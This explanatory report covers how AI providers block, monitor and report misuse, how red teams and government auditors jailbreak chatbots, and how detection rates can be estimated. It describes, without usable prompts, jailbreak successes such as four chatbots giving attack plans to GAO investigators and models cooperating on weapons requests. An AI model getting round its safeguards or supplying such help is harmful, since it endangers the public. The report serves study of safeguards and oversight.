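# Public reporting of AI safeguard performance and its effect on deterring misuse

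## What are safeguards, red-team failures and deterrence?

Companies that run AI models use safeguards against misuse: they refuse harmful requests, watch for people who make them and close those people's accounts. They also pay people to attack these safeguards and find the gaps. Public reporting of safeguard performance means publishing how much harmful use a company catches, how much it misses, and how well its safeguards stand up to attack. Customers and regulators use these figures to judge a product. People thinking of using a model to hurt others can also read them, and may be more or less deterred as a result.

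In this report, a provider is a company that offers a model to users, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) or Google DeepMind (Gemini). A safeguard is any measure that stops or catches harmful use of a model. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause or prepare harm. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse in nearly the same way and distinguishes it from mistakes and from cases where an AI system itself acts against its developer's intent.

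### What happens to a harmful request

Suppose someone with an undergraduate degree in biology asks a chatbot for help turning a pathogen into a weapon. Providers' defences differ, so the account below of how the request is handled is a composite, drawn mostly from Anthropic's publications about biological weapons and OpenAI's about violence.

A model's first defence against misuse is its own training. Developers use feedback from human or AI raters to train it to decline harmful requests, and when this works, the person gets only a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google technical paper, rates these training methods as not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. It describes separate classifiers as a standard second line of defence for the most advanced models.

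A classifier in this sense is another AI model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. One checks the user's request and another checks the model's answer. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic built its classifiers. Staff wrote down which uses to prohibit, which come close to a threat but may be permissible, and which are clearly fine. They then generated artificial examples of all three and trained language models on them. The classifiers run in real time and can stop an answer before it is complete. According to the system card for *Claude Fable 5*, an Anthropic model from June 2026, cyber requests that trigger its classifiers are passed to an older model, Opus 4.8, rather than simply blocked.

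Refusals and real-time classifiers are the layers that block a response. If both fail and the model answers, the person already has the text, regardless of what the provider does next.

The next safeguard, offline monitoring, reviews conversations afterwards. Anthropic reports that these systems perform better than the real-time classifiers because they can use more computing power and no user is waiting, though they cannot intervene right away. They also let the company estimate how often the blocking layer fails. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that some risks only show over time, because a message that looks harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several.

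When the automated systems flag an account, trained staff read the exchange in context. They may dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. If a violation merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, close the user's other accounts and stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal. A ban is meant to prevent further requests, so it doesn't undo any help the user has already received. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, also reports milder steps: ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

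As a last step, OpenAI notifies the police in the few cases where conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people. Not every banned account is referred. *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems detected an account in June 2025 and the company banned it. OpenAI considered telling the police but decided against it because it saw no credible or imminent planning. Canadian police allege that the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. A tally of accounts caught would correctly include this one, which suggests that such a tally can convey little.

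The threshold for referral also changes. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI typically referred some 15 to 30 cases a year as of mid-2025. Constantin cites OpenAI's own figure of more than 200 for the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI says it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account today, so at least part of the rise probably comes from a changed rule, and the rise alone doesn't show that the number of dangerous users has grown.

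Some safeguards apply before a user types anything. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the research organisation GovAI, includes filtering dangerous material out of training data and controlling who gets access. Anthropic, for instance, exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifiers so that legitimate scientists can work, but continues to monitor them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review, safeguards should be layered because every current technique is flawed but the combination is much stronger. How much stronger depends on whether a single attack can defeat several layers at once.

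### Red teams and what counts as a failure

A red team is a group of employees, contractors or outside researchers whom a provider engages to attack its safeguards and find where they fail. A real attacker might put in far more effort than a test allows, so Shah and colleagues propose to compensate by giving the red team advantages such as full knowledge of the defences or looser settings on them. They also want the red team kept separate from the people who built the safeguards, who may share the same blind spots. Anthropic also has a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay invited people who find and report a serious gap.

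A safeguard failure occurs when the model answers a harmful request, or harmful use goes unnoticed, despite the safeguards. The opposite error is the false positive, where a safeguard flags or blocks legitimate use. Tightening a classifier tends to reduce failures but increase false positives, so reporting only one of them would not show the tradeoff a provider had chosen.

Some failures matter much more than others. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak works for only a few harmful requests, while a universal one works for a wide range. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as universal only if it reliably gets past both the model and the classifiers around it. In a companion report on the same safeguards, Anthropic says it is most concerned about jailbreaks that draw out detailed and accurate information on most questions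 in a domain.

The experts Anthropic consulted thought that a model would add risk mostly by helping weapons projects with long processes that need repeated interaction. One answered question does little for such a project, so the measures described in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* do not aim to stop narrow jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. The company also discounts jailbreaks that make the model much less capable, since a muddled answer is unlikely to help an attacker.

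"The red team broke the safeguards" can mean that the team obtained one textbook fact or that it found a working method for an entire field of weapons research. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks in testing, and it says it found remedies for them. A reader who knows only the number of failures cannot tell how serious the worst one was.

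### Deterrence by denial, by punishment, and displacement

Unlike everything discussed so far, deterrence happens before a request is made, when a person considers making it and decides not to. It depends on the perceived detection rate, which is the would-be misuser's estimate of the chance of being caught or blocked. The true rate affects deterrence only by shaping that estimate.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attempt by making it look likely to fail or to take too much effort or money. For example, clothes shops use tags that spill ink if a thief forces them off, which ruins the clothes and makes stealing them pointless even when no guard is watching. Refusals and blocking classifiers can deter misuse in the same way, but only if people believe they work.

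Deterrence by punishment discourages people by making a penalty look likely. Drivers brake when they see a speed camera because they expect a fine, even though the camera cannot slow the car. Offline monitoring works in a similar way. It does not block the answer, so it can deter misuse only through the ban or police visit that may follow. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warns that people who circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access or face "other penalties".

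One recent measure both blocks misuse and tries to deter it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that when a user tries to generate sexual abuse material involving children, ChatGPT blocks the request and shows a message pointing the user to help with stopping such behaviour. The account is also suspended for 24 hours as a warning. OpenAI wrote the message with child-protection organisations and an academic researcher, with the stated aim of deterring people. Whether the message deters them is a separate question from whether the block works.

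Displacement occurs when a deterred person moves to another tool instead of giving up. In AI, that tool is often an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained weights for anyone to download. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, from AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI companies on safety, points out that anyone who has a model's weights can easily disable its safeguards. A provider that deters every misuser may therefore prevent a great deal of harm or very little, depending on how good the alternatives are.

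Providers already act as if publication affects attempted misuse. In its 2025 report, Anthropic withheld details of the threats it had prioritised because it judged that publishing them could make attempted misuse more likely. It offers no measurement to support this judgement.

### Why the safeguards now carry the argument

Until the spring of 2025, providers could mostly avoid reporting how well their safeguards worked. Shah and colleagues distinguish two ways of arguing that a model is safe from misuse. In an "inability" case, the provider uses tests of the model's capabilities to argue that it cannot cause the harm. In a "red teamed" case, the provider accepts that the model has the dangerous capability and uses the results of attacks on the safeguards to argue that people cannot access it. Providers had relied on inability cases, and if a model lacks dangerous capabilities, a jailbreak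 does little more than embarrass the provider.

That changed within about three months. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this. AI Lab Watch records that OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, and xAI with an August announcement about Grok 4. All four companies now said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that safeguards kept the risk down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same account of the year.

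The evidence that came with these claims was uneven. AI Lab Watch thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though not full proof of safety. It found that Google DeepMind had given almost no information, and that xAI had mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked. It also held that the companies had never properly supported their older claims that their previous models were harmless. On that view, the shift made providers more candid about the danger, but some of them still gave as little evidence as before.

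By 2026 the same form of argument had spread to hacking. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company judged the model fit for release because of its safeguards. Such a safety claim can go out of date, since a new universal jailbreak may weaken it overnight and a repair may restore it a week later. Shah and colleagues also concede that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to connect that difficulty to the overall risk.

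### Who reads the figure

One result in that OpenAI announcement illustrates the difficulty. In the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

A would-be misuser may conclude that an attempt will almost certainly fail, or he may notice that about one test request in twelve got past the model's refusals and plan to keep trying. His choice depends on what he believed beforehand and whether he expects the other safeguards to catch him while he tries.

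Customers and the public want to know whether the product is safe, and customers also want to know whether it will interfere with their work. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, but the refusal figure does not measure how often this happens. Comparing providers is also hard. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* warns business buyers that red-team results vary widely and can mislead. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.5 gives success rates for attackers who get up to 200 attempts, which makes its numbers hard to compare with OpenAI's. Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests, and *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) repeats the figure without further detail. The 98% figure does not justify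 ranking Meta above OpenAI, whose figure is 91.5%, because the requests and the subject both differ.

Regulators, auditors and outside scientists need details that the headline figure omits, including who wrote the test requests, how hard the attackers tried, and whether the figure covers the model alone or all the layers. OpenAI presents the 91.5% as an improvement in the model's refusals, so readers can't tell from it how much the classifiers would have stopped. It also isn't a detection rate, the share of all actual misuse that the safeguards catch, because test requests are not a sample of what real misusers do.

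A provider cannot publish a figure for one of these groups and keep it from the others, so it has to decide what to report, in how much detail and to whom. That decision depends on whether believing that safeguards work stops people from attempting misuse, whatever the true detection rate. If it does, an honest account of the failures could encourage some people whom a vaguer or more flattering one would have deterred. Someone then has to estimate how large that effect is and whether accurate reporting is worth it.

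## What do AI providers publish about the misuse they catch and miss?

AI providers publish safeguard results in three main forms. A system card is a long technical document published with a new model, and it includes results from tests run before release. A threat report describes real cases of misuse that the company found. Enforcement counts give totals of banned accounts, appeals and reports to child-protection bodies. Anthropic publishes all three in enough detail to show what a reader can learn from each. Outsiders, including rival companies, also publish results. In November 2026, US government auditors published results from secret tests of four chatbots.

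### Test results in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 covers one model offered in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations.

The simplest test uses single harmful requests. Anthropic sent the model prompts in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy and counted an answer as harmless if it did not help with the harm. Through the API, which software developers use, 94.67% of answers were harmless. On claude.ai, the consumer website, 99.53% were harmless, because the model there also follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules. The model therefore gave some help on about 53 of every 1,000 harmful prompts through the API and about 5 of every 1,000 on the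 website.

The API result was worse than those of four earlier Claude models, which ranged from 96.34% for Opus 5 to 97.09% for Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes most of the gap with Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. Its grading is strict enough that many of the answers it marked as failures actively discouraged drug use.

Anthropic also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests. It refused none of the harmless but sensitive requests sent through the API and 0.34% of those sent on claude.ai. Neither test included the classifiers and monitoring that surround the model in real use, so the failure rate on harmful requests does not show how likely an attempt at misuse is to succeed.

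Longer conversations give a model more chances to make a mistake. Anthropic tests this by having another Claude model play a user who gradually steers towards something harmful, following a plan that Anthropic's policy experts wrote. In the child-safety tests, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 84% (±6 points) of conversations through the API and 100% on claude.ai. Through the API, it did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Each subject has its own marking scheme, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores between subjects.

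Models that act as agents, running code or operating a computer, get separate tests. Anthropic's *Model Report* (2026, updated 2 October) describes two. The first consists of 61 requests for prohibited hacking work, such as writing malware, each run ten times. The second consists of 112 harmful computer tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission. Claude Opus 5.5, the company's new leading model, refused 81.0% of the hacking requests and 79.5% of the computer tasks. Mythos 5.1 did better, at 88.5% and 87.5%. The rates were 85.2% and 79.5% for Sonnet 5.5, and 84.3% and 82.6% for the small Haiku 5.5.

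The newest leading model failed to refuse almost one hacking request in five, though it was tested without the product's other safeguards. Small differences between models mean little here, since the gap between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on hacking is only two or three of the 61 requests. The change since Haiku 4.5 is much larger. That model refused only 66.6% of the hacking requests and helped with 88.7% of the permitted security tasks, compared with 98.9% for Haiku 5.5. A provider can therefore improve a model so that it refuses more harmful requests and also helps with more permitted ones.

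Anthropic tests its hacking classifiers separately. A detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything related to hacking to a second AI model, and the two together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of recall, or detection rate, meaning that they flagged essentially all the harmful examples. The test covers only examples that the company assembled, and a near-perfect score doesn't show where the classifiers would fail.

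Anthropic ran a more realistic test for one kind of request, finding security flaws in software. It sampled actual traffic, had an AI model grade it, and measured how much its classifiers blocked. Fable 5.1 interfered with less defensive work than Fable 5 had, while the safeguards on Sonnet 5 missed some of the forbidden requests. However, Anthropic drew the sample from traffic that its own monitoring had picked out, so the test's count of misses leaves out any misuse that the monitoring overlooked.

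### How many times did the red teams succeed?

Three outside firms tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaches of the safeguards. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted repair work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows. Four of those ten still ended in a working exploit, with help from a second, weaker model.

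The number of failures is therefore 11 if every break the testers reported counts, four if only those that left them with a working exploit count, and zero if Fable 5.1 has to write the whole exploit itself. Anthropic gives enough detail for readers to decide which count to use. A company that published only the zero would be accurate but would omit most of what its red team had learned.

The other two firms had less success. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and could not produce anything that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker, trained on many red-teaming strategies, to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful information for only two, both dual-use. Gray Swan also tested 24 separate scenarios with known security flaws, and the attacker produced no working exploits.

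Anthropic also runs its own automated attacks, in which an AI model without safeguards can call the protected model up to 400 times while trying to complete a task such as building ransomware. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The company can repeat the test whenever it changes its safeguards, although the results depend on the attacking model's skill.

Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily others could find it. The company has found no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level, "critical", for Fable 5.1. It describes jailbreaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". That description fits the test results, though a real attacker could spend far more than 74 hours.

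Nobody can convert OpenAI's 91.5% refusal figure for Astra into hours of attack or numbers of exploits. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's latest ones. VentureBeat counted 153 pages in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and 60 in the one for GPT-5. Still, a short card that gave the number of attacks, the time spent and the worst result would be more useful than a long one that did not.

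### Threat reports

System cards cover attacks that a provider arranged. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes activity by people who were not working for the company, which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This activity included hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

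Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable or new, and it says they are not typical. The report therefore cannot show how common misuse is or how much of it Anthropic catches. For example, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News (2026) mentions nine influence operations, but the total on Claude in the months the report covers could have been ten or a thousand.

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, but disruption can come after serious harm. One group, which the company links to Russian espionage, took mail records from at least eight organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, extracted data belonging to roughly 200 organisations after breaking into one software supplier. These cases include safeguard failures by definition,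 because harmful use went unnoticed for some time, but Anthropic reports them as catches because it eventually noticed.

A count of misuse cases would be more useful if it also gave the delay between the first harmful request and the ban, and how the company learned of each case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's own detection tools and enforcement team as sources, along with outside intelligence partners and public information. If a partner reports a user whom the company's own systems had overlooked, the case counts as a catch for the company but a miss for its automated safeguards.

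Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. It says these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking, and the safeguards may have worked. People may also have been deterred from trying, or they may have misused the models without being noticed. In addition, Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it was available for only the last part of the period. The report has no figure that would distinguish between these explanations.

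Earlier reports made broader claims without giving a rate to support them. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic (2025) called its safety measures "generally effective" but acknowledged that criminals kept looking for ways around them. By September 2026 the company was more cautious about biology. It said Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Boston 25 News reports that the company "cannot make that same assurance" for current models, so it has restricted a wide range of biological questions. This statement is frank about what the models might be able to do, but it doesn't include how often people get past the restrictions.

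One Anthropic study does state how many accounts it analyzed. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other offensive tools. This percentage leaves out misusers who weren't caught, so if malware is easier to detect than, say, research on a victim, malware writers will make up a larger share of the banned accounts than of all misusers.

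### Counts of bans, appeals and reports

Enforcement counts include ordinary cases as well as remarkable ones. The latest edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers January to June 2026. The company's earlier reports, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) from January, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) from August, and *Platform Security* (2025), take the figures back to July 2024. The last column in the table is calculated from the company's rounded totals.

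| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. The totals alone don't show why. Anthropic may have had many more users, more people may have tried to misuse Claude, or the company may have become better at finding them. Anthropic gives neither the number of active accounts nor an estimate of how many accounts broke the rules without being banned.

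Many of the bans may have nothing to do with misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic said it banned accounts for violating its usage policy. By January 2026 it also listed violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The total could therefore include people who opened an account from an unsupported country as well as people who asked for help with a weapon. Anthropic does not break the 11.4 million bans down by reason, so readers cannot tell how many of those people meant to cause harm.

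Appeals give some information about mistaken bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%, which could mean that the company banned more innocent people or that it became more willing to reverse bans. Only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed in each of the last two periods. The people who appeal are probably more likely to be innocent than those who don't, so one cannot apply the 11% to all bans and conclude that more than a million were wrong. Appeals also don't reveal the misuse that the company missed, because those users were never banned.

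The child-protection figures are more detailed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives such reports. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with a database of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images not yet in the database, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. The remaining 254 reports fall outside these three categories.

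The corresponding totals for 2025 were 613 for the first half and 5,005 for the second. The three totals are not directly comparable because the company counted pieces of content in 2025 and reports in 2026, and its detection methods changed. In August 2025 it mentioned only hash matching, but by January 2026 it was also using classifiers. The 2,018 reports from the newer classifier suggest that hash matching alone had been missing a lot of material, so at least part of the increase probably reflects better detection.

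Someone who reads that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months may conclude that the company catches nearly all misusers, and be deterred. To check that conclusion, they would need to know how many misusers were not banned.

### What outside testers have found

Rival AI companies have sometimes tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes an exchange in August 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with little resistance when asked to plan terrorist attacks, design biological weapons or make drugs. OpenAI found that Claude models were more vulnerable than its own to certain jailbreaks. Both companies cautioned that the tests were artificial, and Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. All of these models are now old, but the exercise had an advantage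 over companies' tests of their own products because neither company had a reason to flatter the other's models, and each published the weaknesses it found under the model's name.

The most prominent recent test came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for the US Congress. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, investigators posing as ordinary users tried to get help planning attacks from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing meant to kill many people and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four resisted in some way, but the investigators got usable information from each one in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO released its report, dated 16 October, on 18 November.

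The GAO checked the plans with research and outside experts and judged them largely viable. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), a bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive would detonate. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the answers also included inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and gave an attack date on which no event was scheduled. The investigators also used other sources and their own experience to put the plans together, so the plans' quality doesn't reflect the chatbots' answers alone.

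The report shows that, in spring 2026, a persistent person with some skill could get past the safeguards of four leading consumer products within a day. It does not show how often this would happen, because each product was tested only once. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that this was too few tests for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between companies. Headlines named all four products, but the detailed findings refer only to platforms A to D. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) points out that readers cannot tell which company's model produced which plan. Claude and ChatGPT both produced attack information, but outsiders cannot tell from the report whether either helped with the bomb.

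Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had offered anything beyond an ordinary internet search. IBTimes UK reports that the GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The lack of a comparison is a serious gap in judging how much danger the chatbots add, but it matters less in judging the safeguards, which in these tests did not do what the companies had built them to do.

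The other objection was that the models were out of date. The investigators had used Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (Tom's Guide, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had made considerable safety improvements since then. OpenAI also took the requests behind 325 of the responses, ran them on its newer GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers overall. The GAO did not verify this. Even if the report is accurate, the test probably overstates the new model's safety, because the investigators had adapted their requests to the old model and someone attacking Astra would adapt theirs to Astra.

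Because the tests were secret, they also gave rare evidence of how providers monitor users they don't know are testers, which a red team using accounts known to the provider could not have obtained. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) confirms that the developers had no warning. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not determine whether this was a safety measure or an error. Four accounts are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and a company may have flagged an investigator internally without acting.

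### Can anyone check the figures?

Outsiders mostly have to trust what a provider reports about its own users. After Anthropic's September threat report, Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quoted an X user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". An anonymous post carries little weight, but the complaint is hard to dispute because the conversations are private, the company selects the cases, and outsiders have no list of the cases it left out.

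The Nuclear Threat Initiative's favourable response, *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), relies on the same account. It praises the report for replacing hypothetical arguments with real examples, and describes Anthropic's detection and disruption of the attempts as encouraging. The report is good evidence that people try to misuse Claude, since Anthropic has little reason to invent embarrassing cases. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because it includes only cases that Anthropic found.

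The companies also decide what counts as misuse. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that they are making value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight. In one small example, Anthropic wrote the policy, judged Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks against it and published the result. The GAO has observed that developers have more incentive to improve performance than to address security problems such as malicious use.

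Anthropic says it publishes its threat report because it considers itself responsible for disclosing malicious use of its services. It also hopes the report will help other developers recognise similar activity and give governments a clearer view of new threats. When it introduced its enforcement counts, it wrote that companies building the most advanced AI have a duty to explain how they manage risk. None of these reasons is about deterring misuse. Anthropic may also have commercial reasons for publishing. It was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and Combs notes that critics accuse AI firms of spreading panic to show how powerful their models are.

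Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's technology and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that the agency also had a "rigorous internal debate" about releasing its results, but that silence would have been like "putting your head in the sand". The agency published the finding but withheld its prompts.

The table gives examples of what each provider's figures count and how much they reveal about missed misuse. It includes the OpenAI and Meta figures from the previous section.

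| Provider | Figure | Denominator | Information about misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmless answers and refusals in tests | Test prompts or tasks | Share of test prompts the model failed to handle safely |
| Anthropic | Outside red-team results | Hours or requests, depending on the firm | Candidate breaks, with Anthropic's own assessment |
| Anthropic | Cases in threat reports | None | Harm done before disruption, in some cases |
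| Anthropic | Banned accounts | None | None; successful appeals reveal some wrongful bans |
| Anthropic | Reports to NCMEC | None | None |
| OpenAI | Astra's refusals in cyber jailbreak tests | Test requests | 8.5% not refused |
| OpenAI | Referrals to police | None | None |
| Meta | Muse Spark's refusals of bioweapons requests | Test requests | 2% not refused |

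## How can a provider measure how often its safeguards work?

A provider's detection rate is the number of misuse cases it caught divided by the total number that took place. It can't count the cases that nobody noticed, so it has to estimate the total. Each way of estimating it depends on assumptions that can make the safeguards look better than they are.

### Why a count of catches is not a detection rate

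Suppose people hold 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of them are harmful. The provider's monitoring has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 harmful conversations and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations are harmful. Legitimate conversations outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces more flags than all the real misuse.

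Staff read the 1,090 flagged conversations and confirm 90 cases of misuse. If 900 conversations had been harmful and the monitoring had caught only 10% of them, staff would still have received about 1,090 flags and confirmed 90 cases. Their records would look the same whether the monitoring had missed 10 harmful conversations or 810. This is why nobody can calculate a detection rate from Anthropic's 11.4 million banned accounts.

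Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a system that never flags anything classifies 99.99% of all conversations correctly.

A provider can estimate how much misuse its monitoring misses by reading a random sample of the conversations that were not flagged. This works only for common kinds of misuse. If 10 of roughly 999,000 unflagged conversations are harmful, a team that reads 10,000 of the unflagged conversations has about a one in ten chance of finding even one harmful one.

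### Planting known attacks

A provider can plant harmful requests of its own and count how many the safeguards miss. Because it wrote the requests, it knows exactly how many there are and can calculate the share missed.

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of running *n* independent tests without a single miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 tests, that chance is about 5%. A provider that sees no misses in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. To claim a miss rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the provider would need about 3,000 tests without a miss. If it saw three misses in 300 tests, its best estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

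The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If staff write ten requests and reword each one 30 times, they have 300 tests, but in the worst case they learn only how the safeguards handle ten requests. Ten tests without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

Small tests of monitoring have the same problem. Even if none of the four companies had noticed the GAO's investigators, the result would be compatible with an average detection rate as high as 53%.

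The more serious limitation is that the result holds only for attacks like those in the test. The engineering consortium MLCommons gave 39 models an ordinary safety test and then one with jailbreaks, and all of them did worse on the second.

The measured failure rate also depends on the skill of the people writing the attacks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the security of AI models, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and the expert-guided ones produced 385. If each jailbreak came from a separate attack, about 6% of the random attacks worked and 77% of the expert-guided ones did. A provider that had tested Grok only with random attacks could have published a failure rate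 less than a tenth of the expert-guided rate.

The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker makes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and a good safeguard may stop every variation of the same idea. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the testing firm Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, a risk that a success rate for single attempts would understate.

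### Comparing two detectors

Planted tests show how the safeguards handle attacks that somebody thought of. To estimate how much real misuse the safeguards miss, a provider can compare what two detectors catch when they work independently on the same traffic. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

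Suppose one detector finds 60 confirmed cases of misuse and another finds 50, with 30 cases in common. The first detector found 30 of the second one's 50 cases, which suggests that it finds 60% of all cases. If its 60 cases are 60% of the total, there were 100 cases. Together the detectors found 80 different cases (60 + 50 − 30), so they missed about 20, and their combined detection rate is 80%.

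The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With 25 cases in common instead of 30, the estimated total would be 120.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the detectors having different weaknesses. Suppose there were another 100 cases in a language that neither detector handles. The detectors would still have found only 80 cases, now out of 200, so the true detection rate would be 40%, but the provider would still calculate 80%. Two classifiers trained on the same examples probably miss many of the same cases, so the estimated detection rate will tend to be too high. Two detectors that specialise in different kinds of misuse rarely find the same case, which makes the estimated total too large and the estimated detection rate too low.

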